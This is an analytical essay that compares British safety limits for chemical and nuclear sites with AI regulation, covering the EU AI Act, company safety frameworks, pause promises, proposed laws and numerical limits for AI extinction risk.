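Substitution can preserve most of the benefit. British potters once used glazes containing raw lead compounds, and many workers suffered lead poisoning. Manufacturers then developed glazes with less lead, and found that the body absorbed much less of the lead if it was first melted into a glass and ground up. The law now bans all glazes except those that are lead-free or of low solubility. According to HSE, very few pottery workers have since had to stop working with lead because of their blood lead levels. The ban cost the industry little because a substitute was available. If plant C's product has no substitute, a ban means going without it.

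The operator can also reduce the scale of the plant or people's exposure to it. Storing less of a dangerous chemical shrinks the area that an accident would affect, though it may do little for people living next to the fence. Buying the nearest homes protects the people who move out. Sharing the exposure among more people, however, can meet a limit on individual risk without making the work any safer. Suppose that 20 workers each face a 1 in 2,000 risk of death a year. If the employer replaces them with 100 people who each work a fifth of the hours, each worker's risk falls to 1 in 10,000, but the average number of deaths is still 0.01 a year.

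A regulator might let plant C run for a limited time, but the total risk to a neighbour would depend on how long that is. Ten years at an annual risk of 1 in 2,000 adds up to about 1 in 200, which is more than the 1 in 250 from forty years at the limit. ONR does not generally accept a short duration as a sufficient reason for a higher risk. It may excuse the operator of a facility close to retirement from an expensive improvement, but typically only if the closing date is irrevocable and no more than ten years away. The risk must also stay below the upper limit in the meantime, so this concession would not help plant C.

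The last choice is to raise the limit. Ministers did something like this for Canvey Island when they judged the remaining risk there to be just tolerable. Raising the limit openly at least lets the neighbours know what risk they face and who has imposed it on them, which they would not learn from a regulator who kept finding reasons to doubt the estimate. But each difficult case could raise the limit a little further, until it only reflects what industry can achieve. A published exception for one named plant, with an end date, would do less damage than a new general limit.

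### Sellafield's waste silos

A company can empty a chemical plant, or stop training an AI model before it becomes more capable, but closing a radioactive waste store leaves the dangerous waste in place.

The Magnox Swarf Storage Silo, at the Sellafield nuclear site in north-west England, is one of the most hazardous nuclear facilities in Britain. Its 22 concrete compartments, built in four stages between 1964 and 1983, hold about 10,000 cubic metres of waste, mostly strips of magnesium alloy that once covered reactor fuel. The metal can catch fire, so the operator keeps it under water, which has become radioactive.

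ONR's *Magnox Swarf Storage Silo Retrievals Project* (2022) judges the risk from the silo to be unacceptable, mainly because the older parts of the building may not withstand the sort of earthquake expected once in 1,000 years. Such a failure could release a large amount of contaminated water above ground. An order to close the silo would achieve nothing, because nobody has added bulk waste since the 1990s. The only way to remove the danger is to take the waste out.

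Removing the waste is also risky, because machines have to lower grabs into the compartments and disturb it, which can release hydrogen. ONR and the other organisations that supported the work accepted that it would increase the risk for a time and might reopen old leaks. In April 2022 ONR agreed that Sellafield Ltd, the company that runs the site, could start on one compartment, because the company had done everything reasonably practicable to control the risk of the work. Preparations had taken more than twenty years. The company plans to remove the bulk of the waste by 2045–50.

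Slow progress in emptying a waste store is itself a safety problem. Suppose a store has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious release each year if left alone, or about 5% over 50 years. Emptying it doubles the yearly chance to 1 in 500 while the work lasts, then removes it. If the work takes ten years, the total chance is about 2%, so emptying the store is clearly better. If it takes 25 years, the total is about 5%, the same as leaving the store alone for 50 years. In practice, the comparison favours retrieval more than this, because an abandoned building gets weaker every year, the danger falls as waste leaves the store, and waste left in place would still be there after 50 years.

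A strict limit on temporary risk can cause such delays. In *Regulation of UK Nuclear Legacy Facilities*, McFadden (2020), writing from within ONR, says that people did not accept a short-term increase in risk in the past, which led to inaction while the buildings decayed and the job became harder. He also says that ONR's earlier approach relied too much on procedure and that the standards for the work were unrealistic for buildings in such poor condition. The Nuclear Decommissioning Authority, the public body that owns the site, also concluded that the traditional approach produced solutions that were too slow and too difficult. In 2014 ONR adopted a strategy to speed up the work and accept simpler equipment that is good enough for the job.

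ONR still considers how far the temporary risk would exceed its limits, how uncertain the estimates are, and whether the long-term reduction justifies the increase. It may let the work exceed a policy limit but not a legal one. The legal dose limits therefore protect the people emptying the silo just as they protect any other radiation worker, even though the silo's risk is above the tolerable level.

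The silo has also leaked into the ground, and ONR's response shows how much a feasibility-based duty depends on what the operator can do. The leak began in the 1970s and later almost stopped, but in November 2019 Sellafield Ltd reported that the oldest part of the silo was losing water again, at first about 1.3 cubic metres a day and later about 2.4. ONR found that the company had broken a licence condition to contain radioactive material so far as is reasonably practicable, and sent it an enforcement letter. The company then improved its understanding of the leak and began developing ways to monitor and reduce it. ONR (2023) concluded that the company was now complying and that the risk was ALARP, although the leak had not slowed and ONR accepted that it might continue for decades.

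Evidence from the 1970s gives that conclusion some support. Inspectors found then that clay close to the silo had trapped most of the escaped radioactivity, and they thought that trying to seal the cracks could damage the structure. ONR still considers the leak's risk to workers and the public low. But the silo loses 2.4 cubic metres of radioactive water a day, or nearly 900 a year, and the law permits this because nobody has a reasonable way to stop it.

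The silo is one of four old ponds and silos at Sellafield that ONR watches especially closely. ONR has also called the risk from a second, the Pile Fuel Cladding Silo, unacceptable. Its waste can burn, so the operator fills the silo with argon gas to keep oxygen out. Nuclear Engineering International reported significant delays at that silo and at one of the ponds, but ONR says workers have now begun removing waste from all four.

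Sellafield is a good argument for a narrow exception to the limit. The work may exceed the limit because it is the safest way to deal with waste that already exists. That reason does not apply to an operator who wants to create a new hazard to make a valuable product. The site's history also supports applying limits early. According to McFadden, the builders of many early nuclear facilities gave little thought to how anyone would later empty them. If a regulator had required a workable removal plan before any waste went in, the silo might never have become so dangerous.

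### Whom the limit protects and what it costs

Defenders of an upper limit say it stops society from sacrificing a few people for the benefit of everyone else. Suppose plant C makes a medicine that saves five lives a year across the country. Its accidents kill 0.2 neighbours a year on average, so the plant saves 4.8 lives a year overall. But each neighbour has a 1% chance of being killed by the plant over its remaining 20 years, and most of them will never need the medicine. On an equity-based view, the benefit to the patients does not entitle the company to impose that risk on the neighbours.

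Critics reply that closing the plant also kills people. The five patients who would die every year without the medicine are individuals too, and a rule that counts only the deaths the plant causes leaves them out.

Often the company can meet the limit and still make the medicine. If the 400 neighbours live in 160 homes worth £300,000 each, buying them all would cost £48 million. Five lives a year are worth £10 million at the government's valuation, so the benefit would cover the cost in about five years. The limit then makes the people who gain from the plant pay for its neighbours' safety. This works only if the people can be separated from the hazard, so it would not work for an activity that endangered a whole country.

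The objection about sacrifice is also weaker when the same people bear the risk and receive the benefit, as with the patients whom dose limits exempt. If a treatment gives someone a 1 in 2,000 chance of dying but saves them from a 1 in 100 chance, a limit of 1 in 10,000 would rule out the treatment and harm the person it was meant to protect. A limit should therefore apply to risks that people impose on others, and allow for those that people accept for their own good.

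When the neighbours cannot move and the patients have no other medicine, defenders of the limit have to say that imposing a high risk of death on someone is worse than failing to prevent a larger number of deaths. Many people believe something like this. For example, few would let a surgeon kill one patient to save five others with the organs. But a 1 in 2,000 risk is very different from certain death, and everyone who drives a car imposes some risk on strangers. The principle supports having a limit somewhere, but it doesn't show that the limit should be 1 in 10,000.

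At plant B, the criticism is that the limit wastes money rather than that it prevents production. The operator has to spend £60 million to save 1.6 lives, or £37.5 million per life. At £2 million per life, the same money could save 30 people elsewhere. This comparison is partly hypothetical, because a private company would probably not have spent the money saving other people. It is much stronger where the public pays, as at Sellafield, because the government could spend the money on hospitals or safer roads instead.

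Both sides have few real cases to cite. HSE says its limits "rarely bite", because most British industries do much better than they require. The limits have therefore probably prevented few useful activities, but there is little evidence that they have saved many lives. That experience comes from established industries and may be a poor guide to a new one.

### Robinson and Francis's case against risk targets

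Richard Robinson and Gaye Francis, Australian engineers who specialise in due diligence, think that a duty to take precautions should not involve target levels of risk. In their podcast episode *SFAIRP vs ALARP*, they treat the two terms as different tests and say that organisations should work towards SFAIRP. They rely on Victoria's Occupational Health and Safety Act 2004, which they read as requiring the highest level of precaution that is reasonably practicable. They think the courts expect an organisation always to be diligent, but not always to be right.

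Engineers Australia, the profession's national body, uses Robinson's diagram of the two approaches in its guidance and sees SFAIRP's main advantage as its focus on reasonable precautions instead of levels of risk. Under both approaches, the operator finds the hazards, puts precautions in place and maintains them. The approaches differ in how the operator decides when to stop looking for more precautions. Under what Robinson and Francis call ALARP, an operator may stop once the calculated risk is below the target. If an accident follows, the injured will ask why the operator left out a £50,000 alarm, and the operator cannot answer them by citing a calculated risk of 1 in 200,000.

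British regulators would agree about the alarm. HSE says that SFAIRP and ALARP call for the same test, and the duty continues below the broadly acceptable level, so much of the disagreement is about what ALARP means. But ONR does normally stop asking for improvements once a risk is broadly acceptable, which is the practice Robinson and Francis criticise. It insists that this is "not a green light" for operators to stop looking. Fingleton's proposal to treat broadly acceptable risks as ALARP unless there are strong reasons not to would bring the law closer to what Robinson and Francis oppose.

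An operator still has to consider the level of risk. To decide whether a £60 million building is a reasonable precaution, someone has to judge roughly how likely the accident is and how many people it would kill. A rough judgement is enough, which is an advantage over a numerical limit when nobody can estimate the risk reliably.

Robinson and Francis's argument is weakest for plant C. The operator has taken every known precaution and so has shown all the diligence a court could require, yet each neighbour still faces a risk five times the limit. They could reply that engineers should choose precautions and legislators should decide which activities to allow. That would be consistent, and close to ONR's separation between the legal duty and its policy on tolerable risk. But a country that adopted their test would still need a separate law, or a regulator with the power to refuse permission,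 to keep plant C from running.

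## How to tell which kind of limit an AI rule contains

The wording of an AI rule often leaves it unclear whether the rule would stop the equivalent of plant C, a model that nobody knows how to make safe enough. Words such as "unacceptable" and "threshold" appear both in rules that would stop such a model and in rules that would allow it. Four questions help to tell the two kinds of rule apart.

1. *Is there a ceiling?* A ceiling is a point that the developer may not pass. Many AI rules contain thresholds that only bring extra duties. The EU, for example, presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it. Developers may still train larger models, but they have to assess and reduce the risks.
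2. *Does the ceiling refer to a risk, a capability or a use?* A risk threshold gives a probability and a severity of harm. A capability threshold names something a model can do, such as giving a beginner real help with a biological weapon. Developers can test for that without estimating how often anyone would try it. A ban on a use applies to what people do with a system, however capable it is.
3. *Does cost, feasibility or competition excuse a breach?* Factory owners have long pleaded cost and feasibility. AI developers also argue that holding back achieves little if a rival releases an equally dangerous model.
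4. *Who can order a halt?* It may be a regulator, a court or only the company itself.

The British limit on radiation doses at work is a ceiling. It limits the dose as a proxy for risk, and it allows no excuse for a breach. Inspectors can stop work that exceeds it.

### The EU's banned uses

Article 5 of the EU AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans a short list of uses. Companies may not build facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting photographs from the internet. Employers may not use AI to infer their workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. As with the British ban on 2-naphthylamine, the authorities only have to show that the activity is taking place, and a company cannot defend itself by arguing that the alternatives cost more. The authorities can take a banned system off the market and fine the company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide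 turnover, whichever is higher.

Some bans are less absolute. The ban on manipulative AI applies only if a system causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to, so somebody still has to judge the risk. Police may use live facial recognition in public places for a few listed purposes, such as finding a missing person or preventing a terrorist attack, if national law allows it and a court or independent authority approves. Lawmakers weighed the benefits when they wrote these exceptions, and a company cannot add another by showing that its product is useful.

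None of the bans in Article 5 concerns how capable a model is, so a developer could comply with all of them while building a model that would help someone make a biological weapon.

### The dispute over "as far as possible"

Article 9 will apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job, a university place or a public service. The European Commission's 2021 proposal required the residual risk to be "acceptable" and told providers to reduce risks "as far as possible". *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) argues that this wording left no room for considering cost and was unworkable.

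Their evidence comes from medical devices, where EU law uses almost the same words. In 2010 the Commission objected to an international standard because it treated "as far as possible" like ALARP. The standards body then clarified that manufacturers had to reduce every risk without considering the economics. The organisations that certify devices complained that they no longer knew when a manufacturer could stop reducing risk. Some consultants advised their clients to move any cost-benefit analysis to a separate document. Manufacturers now usually show compliance by using "state-of-the-art" measures, a term that seems to mean little more than current good practice.

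A duty that officially ignored cost therefore ended up close to the British starting point of good practice, but some of the reasoning was hidden. The American air quality standards have a similar weakness.

Fraser and Bello y Villarino preferred the European Parliament's amendments, which required providers to reduce risks "as far as technically feasible" and required the residual risk to be "reasonably judged" acceptable. The amendments also allowed providers to weigh a precaution against the system's benefits. Providers would then have to defend their trade-offs openly. A company could judge its own trade-offs generously, particularly when other people bear the risk. Fraser and Bello y Villarino accept that regulators need to guide these judgements and that the people affected need a say in them.

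The final Act, adopted in 2024, combines parts of each draft. The residual risk must be "judged to be acceptable", without the word "reasonably". Providers must reduce risks as far as is technically feasible, as Parliament wanted. But Article 9 covers only risks that a provider may "reasonably" mitigate or eliminate through design, development or technical information, a restriction proposed by the Council, which represents the member states.

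On its own, the phrase "technically feasible" would require plant B's operator to spend the £60 million. The requirement that residual risk be acceptable would close plant C if a risk of 1 in 2,000 is not acceptable. Article 9 therefore contains a ceiling on risk, but the Act gives no figure for it, and in most cases providers assess their own systems.

The Council's restriction makes the position of plant C uncertain. If nobody can reasonably reduce a risk, Article 9 may not cover it, and the provider would then have no duty under that article for the risk that most needs a limit. A court might avoid this result by relying on the requirement that the *overall* residual risk be acceptable. Article 82 also closes part of the gap by letting national authorities act against a high-risk system that complies with the Act but still endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. Like a British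 prohibition notice, this power does not depend on a breach of the law.

### Ceilings that companies set for themselves

The Act treats the largest general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, separately. Their developers must "assess and mitigate" systemic risks, but the Act itself sets no maximum level of risk. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, contains the detail. Developers can show that they comply with the Act by signing the code (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have signed it, but Meta refused.

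Under the code, a company writes its own acceptance criteria for each systemic risk. These are normally tiers of capability, which must be measurable, and the company has to allow a safety margin. It may continue to develop, release or use a model only if it has determined the risks are acceptable. Otherwise it must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model, or improve the safeguards until the risks are acceptable. This part of the code mentions neither cost nor competitors as an excuse, so it would stop the equivalent of plant C.

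However, the company also decides what is acceptable. If it set its criteria at whatever its safeguards could achieve, the ceiling would become a feasibility-based duty. The code guards against this by requiring companies to justify their criteria to the EU's AI Office. The Commission can also require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, so the decision to halt is not the company's alone.

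The code builds on promises that sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. They agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless adequately mitigated, and not to "develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep a risk below its threshold. This is one of the clearest absolute limits in AI policy, and it would close plant C. But each company chooses its own thresholds, with outside advice where appropriate, and nobody can enforce the promise.

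California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes such promises legally binding but sets no maximum level of risk. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. It defines catastrophic risk to include a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. Unlike HSE's criterion for accidents with 50 or more deaths, SB 53 sets no maximum frequency for such incidents, and it does not forbid developers from running the risk.

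The state can fine a developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues say it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. A developer can loosen a framework it finds too strict, but must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law gives officials no power to halt a model.

### What the frameworks commit companies to

The code, the Seoul commitments and SB 53 all depend on what companies write in their frameworks. In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI published scores for 12 of these frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, adapted from practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company could score 54% by matching the best existing practice among its peers on every criterion.

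Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, the maximum risk it will accept. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a condition that anyone could check. The study's criteria allowed a measurable condition in words, so the problem was not only missing numbers. A company with no stated tolerance has no ceiling on risk, because it accepts whatever risk remains after the safeguards it has chosen.

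The study also describes a complete rule, which would pair a sign of danger with a required level of protection. For example, if a model could guide a beginner through making a dangerous virus, the company's filters might have to block 999 out of 1,000 attempts to get that help. A company that could not meet this requirement would have to stop developing or releasing the model until it could. The actual frameworks often use phrases such as "may consider" for a decision to pause, and do not make clear who has the final say.

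These scores need some caution because Stelling and colleagues judged what companies had written, which may differ from what the companies do, and checked whether a commitment was there rather than how good it was. They also acknowledge that scoring is subjective. Siméon Campos, who co-wrote the study, led the earlier paper that supplied the benchmark, and a different benchmark might have produced a different ranking. But the finding on risk tolerance is hard to attribute to the scoring, because any reader can check whether a framework states a maximum risk.

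### Promises to pause and the exception for competitors

Until recently, the best-known promise to stop came from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, the company promised to pause training whenever its models became more capable than its safety measures could handle. The only exception it foresaw was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent.

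In October 2024 Anthropic added a broader exception in a footnote. If another developer passed one of the policy's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, because its model would then add little to the total risk. It would have to acknowledge how high the overall risk was and press the US government to act.

Version 3.0, published in February 2026, dropped the promise to pause regardless of what others do. TIME reported that Anthropic would now delay development if its leaders believed both that the company was leading the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. This new commitment would not apply if Anthropic were in second place, however dangerous its model. The company has revised the policy four more times, and version 3.4 took effect on 8 July. In November its chief executive still called pausing AI development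 "both infeasible and undesirable" (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*), which suggests that the company has not returned to the original promise.

OpenAI's framework of April 2025 has a similar exception with tighter conditions. If a model reaches the "Critical" level of capability, OpenAI must halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. But OpenAI may relax its requirements if it confirms that a rival has released a comparably dangerous model without comparable protection. To do so, it must announce the change publicly, conclude that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and remain more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 was looser, saying that the company's adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

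Under these versions, whether each of the three promises binds its company depends on what competitors do. The justification is marginal risk, the risk that a system adds to a chosen baseline. The Dutch limit on location risk is also marginal, but it was set against children's natural death rate, which a chemical company could not raise. When the baseline is the risk from models already on the market, each release can raise it for the next one.

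Suppose that the risk from existing models is 1 in 10,000 a year and that each new model may increase it by 10%. After 24 releases the risk would be

1/10,000 × 1.1²⁴ ≈ 1/1,000,

or about ten times as high, although every company had obeyed the rule. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could weaken standards across the industry in this way. OpenAI's condition about overall risk is meant to prevent it, but OpenAI itself decides whether the condition holds.

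### British proposals of late 2026

Britain has no law on the safety of frontier AI. On 18 November, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, identified ten gaps. It found that the country had no definition of acceptable harms, no risk thresholds and no power to restrict or halt a model. The government's AI Security Institute tests models before release, but only if developers cooperate.

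The committee wants ministers, accountable to Parliament, to decide which risks society should accept. ONR likewise leaves questions of national need to ministers. The MPs also suggest that developers should have a statutory duty to prevent harm. If the drafters add "so far as is reasonably practicable", the duty will depend on what is feasible and set no upper limit on risk, so Britain will still need separate thresholds and a power to stop a model.

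The committee treats "open-weight" models, which anyone can download and run, as a special problem because they are hard to control once released. An order to withdraw such a model would not remove the copies people already have, so regulators have to apply any limit before release.

On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told senior MPs that countries must "draw a line in the sand" and that humans must always keep control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four guardrails. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts should be able to check developers' work; and AI should serve good purposes and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

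"Always" implies an absolute limit, but the guardrails do not define loss of control or specify who could stop a company from risking it. In the transcript published by Byrne (2026), *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, Burnham calls them the start of a conversation before Britain takes over the presidency of the G20 group of major economies. He also quotes a letter from the AI Security Institute, which believes that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, but is highly uncertain about this. To turn the "always" line into an absolute limit, governments would have to agree on a test, such as whether operators can reliably shut a model down, and forbid any model that failed it.

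### American bills

Members of the US Congress have put forward three serious bills on frontier AI, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). None has become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and give the government power to block dangerous models.

The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval, similar to a nuclear site licence, before releasing an advanced model. The FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so its power to block a model does not rest on a fixed risk limit. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would require models to meet government standards and let the commerce secretary block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to start.

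The SAFE AI Act would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, or how much computing power and other resources go into developing models. Such a limit caps the speed of development. Suppose the abilities of the best models double every four months, and a dangerous level is three doublings, or one year, away. A rule that allowed one doubling every eight months would give researchers an extra year to develop safeguards, but developers could then lawfully reach the dangerous level unless a separate limit on risk or capability stopped them.

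Senator Bernie Sanders wants to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. The ban would set an absolute limit on capability, so neither cost nor competition would excuse a breach. It would need a definition that inspectors could apply before anyone built such a system. In *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, Stanciuc (2026) reported in September that senators did not expect this proposal, Kennedy's bill or a third proposal from Senator Josh Hawley to make progress.

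Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which leaked in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, says the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before it could block a model. The court would not defer to the department or to independent evaluators, and would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the campaign group Encode objects that the bill does not require the court to consider the harm of *not* blocking it. His objection may overstate the problem, because the department would have to explain why the model was dangerous, and the court would presumably weigh that too.

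The draft is nevertheless much weaker than British safety law on this point. A British inspector can stop a dangerous activity and defend the decision later on appeal, whereas Anthropic's draft would require the government to make its case before it could stop a model. The developer's losses would also count as a reason to let the model keep running, so this is a balancing test with no upper limit on risk. The draft would prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. After criticism, Anthropic said it would revise the wording on state laws and suggested that later proposals would address some of the other objections.

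In his November essay, Amodei goes further, proposing legislation that would require risk assessments, testing, auditing, and evaluators who work inside AI companies. The legislation would also pace the development of the most advanced models and set a speed limit to prevent "full recursive self-improvement", in which AI builds more capable AI without people.

The table gives the answers to the four questions for the main rules and proposals.

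| Rule or proposal | Is there a ceiling? | What it refers to | What excuses a breach | Who can order a halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Yes | Uses | Only the listed exceptions | National authorities |
| EU AI Act, Article 9 | Yes, but with no figure | Risk | Possibly that nobody can reasonably reduce the risk | National authorities |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, set by each company | Mainly capabilities | Nothing listed | The company, or the Commission under the Act |
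| Seoul commitments | Yes, set by each company | Risks or capabilities | Nothing listed | The company |
| California's SB 53 | No | – | – | Nobody under this law |
| Anthropic's policy, 2023 | Yes | Capabilities | An extreme emergency | The company |
| Anthropic's policy, February 2026 | Only if it leads the race | Risk of catastrophe | Not being in the lead | The company |
| OpenAI's framework, April 2025 | Yes | Capabilities | A rival's less protected model, on conditions | The company |
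| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Yes, set by the government | Safety standards and speed of progress | Depends on the standards | Commerce secretary |
| MONITOR Act | Yes, release needs approval | Advanced models | Depends on the terms of approval | New federal regulator |
| FRONTIER Act | No binding standard | – | – | Federal government |
| Anthropic's draft bill | No | – | Harm to the developer, users or public counts against a halt | Federal court |

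### Anthropic's pause of November 2026

Anthropic has recently shown how a voluntary halt works. In September its chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must slow down so that work on preventing risks could keep up. On 30 November he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the main and most expensive stage of building a model. The company would use the time to improve security and alignment, the work of making a model behave as its developers intend. It also paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better filters against misuse (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on capabilities.

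No incident prompted the delay, and Amodei did not say that any model had crossed a threshold. Nobody outside Anthropic ordered the delay or can prolong it. Amodei says that the company would stop altogether if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. That would be an absolute limit, but it depends on what the company believes. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

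The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, gave a median estimate that Anthropic's six-week training delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The effect may be small partly because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues and the delay does not bind its rivals. Closing plant C would remove all the risk it imposed on its neighbours, but people exposed to one AI developer's models are usually exposed to its competitors' models too.

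This estimate suggests that a short halt by one company is a poor way to slow the whole field. The pause could still be useful, because Anthropic wants to improve its safeguards, and six weeks of that work could reduce the risk from its next model even if dangerous capabilities arrive at nearly the same time.

Lifland calls the essay a step in the right direction but thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and probably an agreement with China. The forecasters want AI research and development to pause as soon as possible while governments negotiate. If China refused an agreement, they would want the work to resume as slowly as possible without letting China get ahead. Even their plan therefore makes an exception for competition, but only after governments have tried to negotiate an agreement that would make it unnecessary.

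Anthropic plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). Pretraining of its next model could resume that month.

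## How to work out a numerical limit for AI and test a system against it

Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires the remaining risk to be acceptable but gives no figure, and most companies' frameworks are no more precise. Britain has had risk figures for chemical works and nuclear power stations for decades, so one way to find a number for AI is to work out how much risk those figures would allow. The arithmetic is simplest for the worst case, an AI disaster that kills everyone alive, about 8 billion people.

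### Extending the individual limit

If a disaster kills everyone, each person's individual risk equals the probability of the disaster. HSE's limit of 1 in 10,000 a year for a member of the public would therefore allow a 1 in 10,000 chance of human extinction every year. The stricter benchmark for new British nuclear stations would allow 1 in 100,000, and the still stricter Dutch limit on location risk would allow 1 in a million. Each limit would allow a disaster that killed one person in ten at random to be ten times as likely as extinction.

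A risk of 1 in 10,000 a year adds up to about 1% over a century and is equivalent to an average of 800,000 deaths a year. HSE's limit applies to each large plant separately. If five AI developers each used the full allowance, the total risk would be about 1 in 2,000 a year. To keep the total within 1 in 10,000, a regulator would have to divide the allowance among them.

### Extending the limit on accidents with many victims

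With a slope of minus one, the British line for accidents that kill at least N people is F(N) = 0.01/N a year. For 8 billion deaths,

F = 0.01 ÷ 8,000,000,000 = 1 in 800 billion a year.

This limit works out at about once in 800 billion years, and the universe is only about 14 billion years old. An asteroid like the one that killed off the dinosaurs hits the Earth roughly once in 100 million years, which is 8,000 times as often as the limit allows. With a slope of minus two, the limit would be about 1 in 128 billion billion a year.

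### Why the two limits differ by a factor of 80 million

Only the societal limit becomes stricter as the number of victims grows. For an accident that kills everyone exposed to it, the two limits are equal when

0.01/N = 1/10,000, so N = 100.

The individual limit is stricter for groups of fewer than 100 people, and the societal limit is stricter for larger ones. For the world's 8 billion people, the societal limit is 80 million times as strict as the individual one.

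The second calculation extrapolates much too far from its starting point, though the gap between the two results doesn't indicate an error in either calculation. HSE's criterion came from a political decision about industrial sites on one island, and the calculation applies it to a disaster with 160 million times as many victims. HSE doubted whether the criterion was valid even for a burst dam. After an industrial accident, the rest of the country can rescue the injured, compensate families and change the rules, but none of that is possible after extinction. Extinction would also prevent all future generations from existing, which the death toll leaves out. These differences suggest that extinction deserves a stricter limit than straight-line extrapolation would give, but they don't show how much stricter it should be.

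The first calculation is much easier to defend, because it assumes only that people keep their right to protection when everyone else is in danger too. A government that tolerated a risk above 1 in 10,000 would let AI developers impose on everyone in the world a risk that HSE would normally call intolerable for people living beside a chemical works. It makes sense to treat 1 in 10,000 as the loosest limit that follows from British practice, and to leave open how much stricter the limit for AI should be.

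### What experts think the risk is

Nobody can use accident records to calculate the probability of extinction, so the usual substitute is asking experts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023. The median answer was a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, within 100 years.

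Many people who worry about AI expect the danger to come much sooner than that. As a model, suppose that the whole 5% falls within 20 years and that the yearly risk, r, stays constant. Then

(1 − r)²⁰ = 0.95, so r ≈ 0.00256, or about 1 in 390 a year.

This is about 26 times the looser limit, but the answer changes a lot with the assumed period and the people asked. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median estimate of the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among AI specialists and 0.38% among "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, *Forecasting Existential Risks*, 2023).

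| Estimate | Constant yearly risk | Multiple of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% over 20 years (assumed period) | 1 in 390 | 26 |
| 5% over 100 years (researchers, 2023) | 1 in 1,950 | 5 |
| 3% by 2100 (AI specialists, 2022) | 1 in 2,600 | 4 |
| 0.38% by 2100 (superforecasters, 2022) | 1 in 20,000 | 0.5 |

AI as a whole would meet the looser limit only on the superforecasters' estimate. All four estimates exceed 1 in 800 billion by a factor of at least 39 million.

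These figures are weak evidence. In the 2023 survey, respondents asked about AI causing extinction or disempowerment by any route gave a median answer of 5%. Different respondents were asked only about cases where people could not control AI, and their median was 10%, although the narrower event cannot be more likely than the broader one. The surveyed outcome also includes disempowerment, which might kill nobody. The forecasters have a record on other questions, but both groups in the tournament underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. They expected AI to reach gold-medal standard in the International Mathematical Olympiad in about 2030 or later, and it did so in 2025. A constant yearly risk is also a poor model of a technology that changes every few months.

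Still, many well-informed people estimate the risk to be several times higher than a limit that Britain applies to chemical works, so a developer who says the risk is within that limit needs some evidence.

### How long a clean record would have to be

The most direct evidence would be a long period without a disaster. If the true risk is 1 in 10,000 a year, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent years is (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ. By the usual standard of 95% confidence, the record has to be long enough that a system exactly at the limit would have only a 5% chance of producing it:

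(1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ = 0.05, so n ≈ 30,000.

Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three, which divides 3 by the limit to get the length of the record needed. For a limit of 1 in 800 billion per year, the record would have to cover 2.4 trillion years.

Developers run huge numbers of copies of a model at once, but this doesn't shorten the test, because the limit applies to the combined risk from all the copies. A million copies accumulate 30,000 years of operation in 11 days, but each may contribute only a millionth of 1 in 10,000, or 1 in 10 billion a year. Showing that takes 30 billion copy-years, which a million copies would need 30,000 years to accumulate.

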